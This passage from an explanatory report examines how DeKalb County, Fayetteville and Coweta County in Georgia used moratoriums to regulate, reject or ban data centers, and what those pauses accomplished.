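The most likely cause is that planners were working out where data centers should go and on what terms, while residents were now disputing whether the county should allow them at all. Gina Mangham, who objected to the late release of the draft, told the commissioners, "We do not want data centers in DeKalb County, period." A longer buffer or a lower noise limit could not satisfy that demand, because any amendment that regulated data centers would also set out where the county might allow them.

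Bolton argued that the county had to define data centers before it could refuse them. Her point was sound, but a county can define a use and then prohibit it. The DeKalb County (2025) drafts from December through June all allowed data centers in some districts, so opponents had reason to fear that voting for a definition meant voting for the rest of the package.

The process also gave people good reasons to ask for more time. Four of the five councils had wanted a delay in October, and by June residents were still complaining about a draft they had barely seen. Planners kept revising the text, partly in response to objections, which made it harder to give residents a settled version to review. Leaving a final draft unchanged for a month might have resolved that complaint, though probably not the opposition to data centers themselves.

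The June 9 extension made it easier for commissioners to reject the amendment, because the moratorium still had more than three months left. Without the extension, the moratorium would have ended on the day of the vote, and rejecting the amendment could have left the county with neither a moratorium nor standards.

Some factual questions were also unsettled. Commissioner Ted Terry wanted further study of whether large data centers warm the neighborhoods around them, citing research from Arizona State University. Reginald Wells, the county's watershed director, said developers would have to pay for any water and sewer upgrades their projects needed. More research could help with questions like these, but commissioners would still have to decide whether to accept data centers at all.

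After the vote, the planning department said it hoped future rules would build on its work, but it announced no fifth draft. *DeKalb County data center freeze extended* (Dukes, 2026) reports that, as of July 2, several facilities were proposed in southwestern DeKalb and officials were urging residents to keep attending meetings.

The moratorium's status after September 30 is unconfirmed, as is any decision on the Ellenwood campus. If the moratorium lapsed, the county would again have a code that does not define data centers. Its planners warned in January that, without standards, developers could build data centers in unsuitable places.

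### Fayetteville's ban after 35 days

Fayetteville is the seat of Fayette County, just east of Coweta. Crow Holdings, a real estate developer, proposed a data center there along Highway 85, north of the Fayette Pavilion shopping center. The city's planning and zoning commission denied the proposal on January 27, 2026, and the company appealed to the city council.

Two days after the denial, the council unanimously adopted a 90-day moratorium. It covered annexations, rezonings, variances and conceptual site plans for data centers, according to *Georgia Moratoria*. Because it included annexations, it also covered projects on land that wasn't yet in Fayetteville.

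By March 5, with 55 days left on its moratorium, Fayetteville had amended its development code to prohibit new data centers in every zoning district. The city had little time for research because Georgia's 15-day notice rule would have required it to advertise its hearing by about February 18, 20 days after the moratorium began.

A ban is much quicker to draft than standards. Fayetteville didn't need to choose a decibel limit, measure buffers or decide how much electricity use makes a data center large rather than small. It also avoided DeKalb's problem of asking opponents to support rules that would allow some data centers.

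*Georgia Moratoria* attributes the city's moratorium to applications for data centers but doesn't explain why the city made the ban permanent. The most likely explanation is that the Crow Holdings proposal made the council unwilling to decide such cases one at a time.

Local experience may have contributed to Fayetteville's ban. The QTS campus was already under way in Fayette County, and the county's development authority had stopped recruiting data centers. A city with a big campus nearby has less to gain from another than Grantville has from its first. But neither fact is evidence of what council members thought. The council published no rationale, which could matter if a landowner challenges the ban in court.

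Crow Holdings withdrew its appeal on March 18, 13 days after the ban took effect. The timing suggests that the ban contributed, since the company had little reason to expect a favorable decision from a council that had just prohibited data centers. The moratorium probably mattered less to this project, because the planning commission had rejected it before the moratorium began.

### What the moratoriums accomplished

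The clearest effect was delay. Project Sail won approval 11 months after Coweta began its moratorium, and the county spent more than seven of those months rewriting its rules. Prologis stayed with the project through the wait, which also gave residents time to organize, although they might have organized anyway against a 900 MW campus on conservation land.

The length of a moratorium mattered less than whether enough elected officials agreed on what they wanted, and longer moratoriums didn't lead to stricter rules. Fayetteville's council evidently agreed, and it adopted the strictest rule available in five weeks. DeKalb County had spent almost a year on its drafts when the commission rejected them. Coweta County's commissioners agreed on an ordinance but split over the project it was supposed to help them judge.

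In Coweta and DeKalb, some opponents moved from asking for better rules or a better site to demanding a ban. A long moratorium may encourage that shift by keeping the subject on the agenda through repeated hearings. Projects elsewhere may also have changed opinion, or people who had always wanted a ban may have become more active.

*Georgia Moratoria* describes four moratoriums that had ended in permanent rules by late April 2026. Only Fayetteville banned data centers. Coweta County, Athens-Clarke County and Social Circle allowed them under conditions. Athens-Clarke limited them to heavy industrial zones and required closed-loop cooling, and Social Circle required special-use permits even on industrial land.

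Three cases cannot show what would have happened without a moratorium. Grantville rewrote its code without one, but no developer was ready to build there, so it took less risk than Coweta would have. A fair comparison would need governments that had similar projects and politics but differed in whether they paused.

No one has finished a data center under rules from these three moratoriums. Project Sail had no confirmed construction date when the commission approved it, and voters may still overturn its zoning. Until a campus is running, there are no noise readings or water bills to test whether Coweta's ordinance protects the people living next to it.
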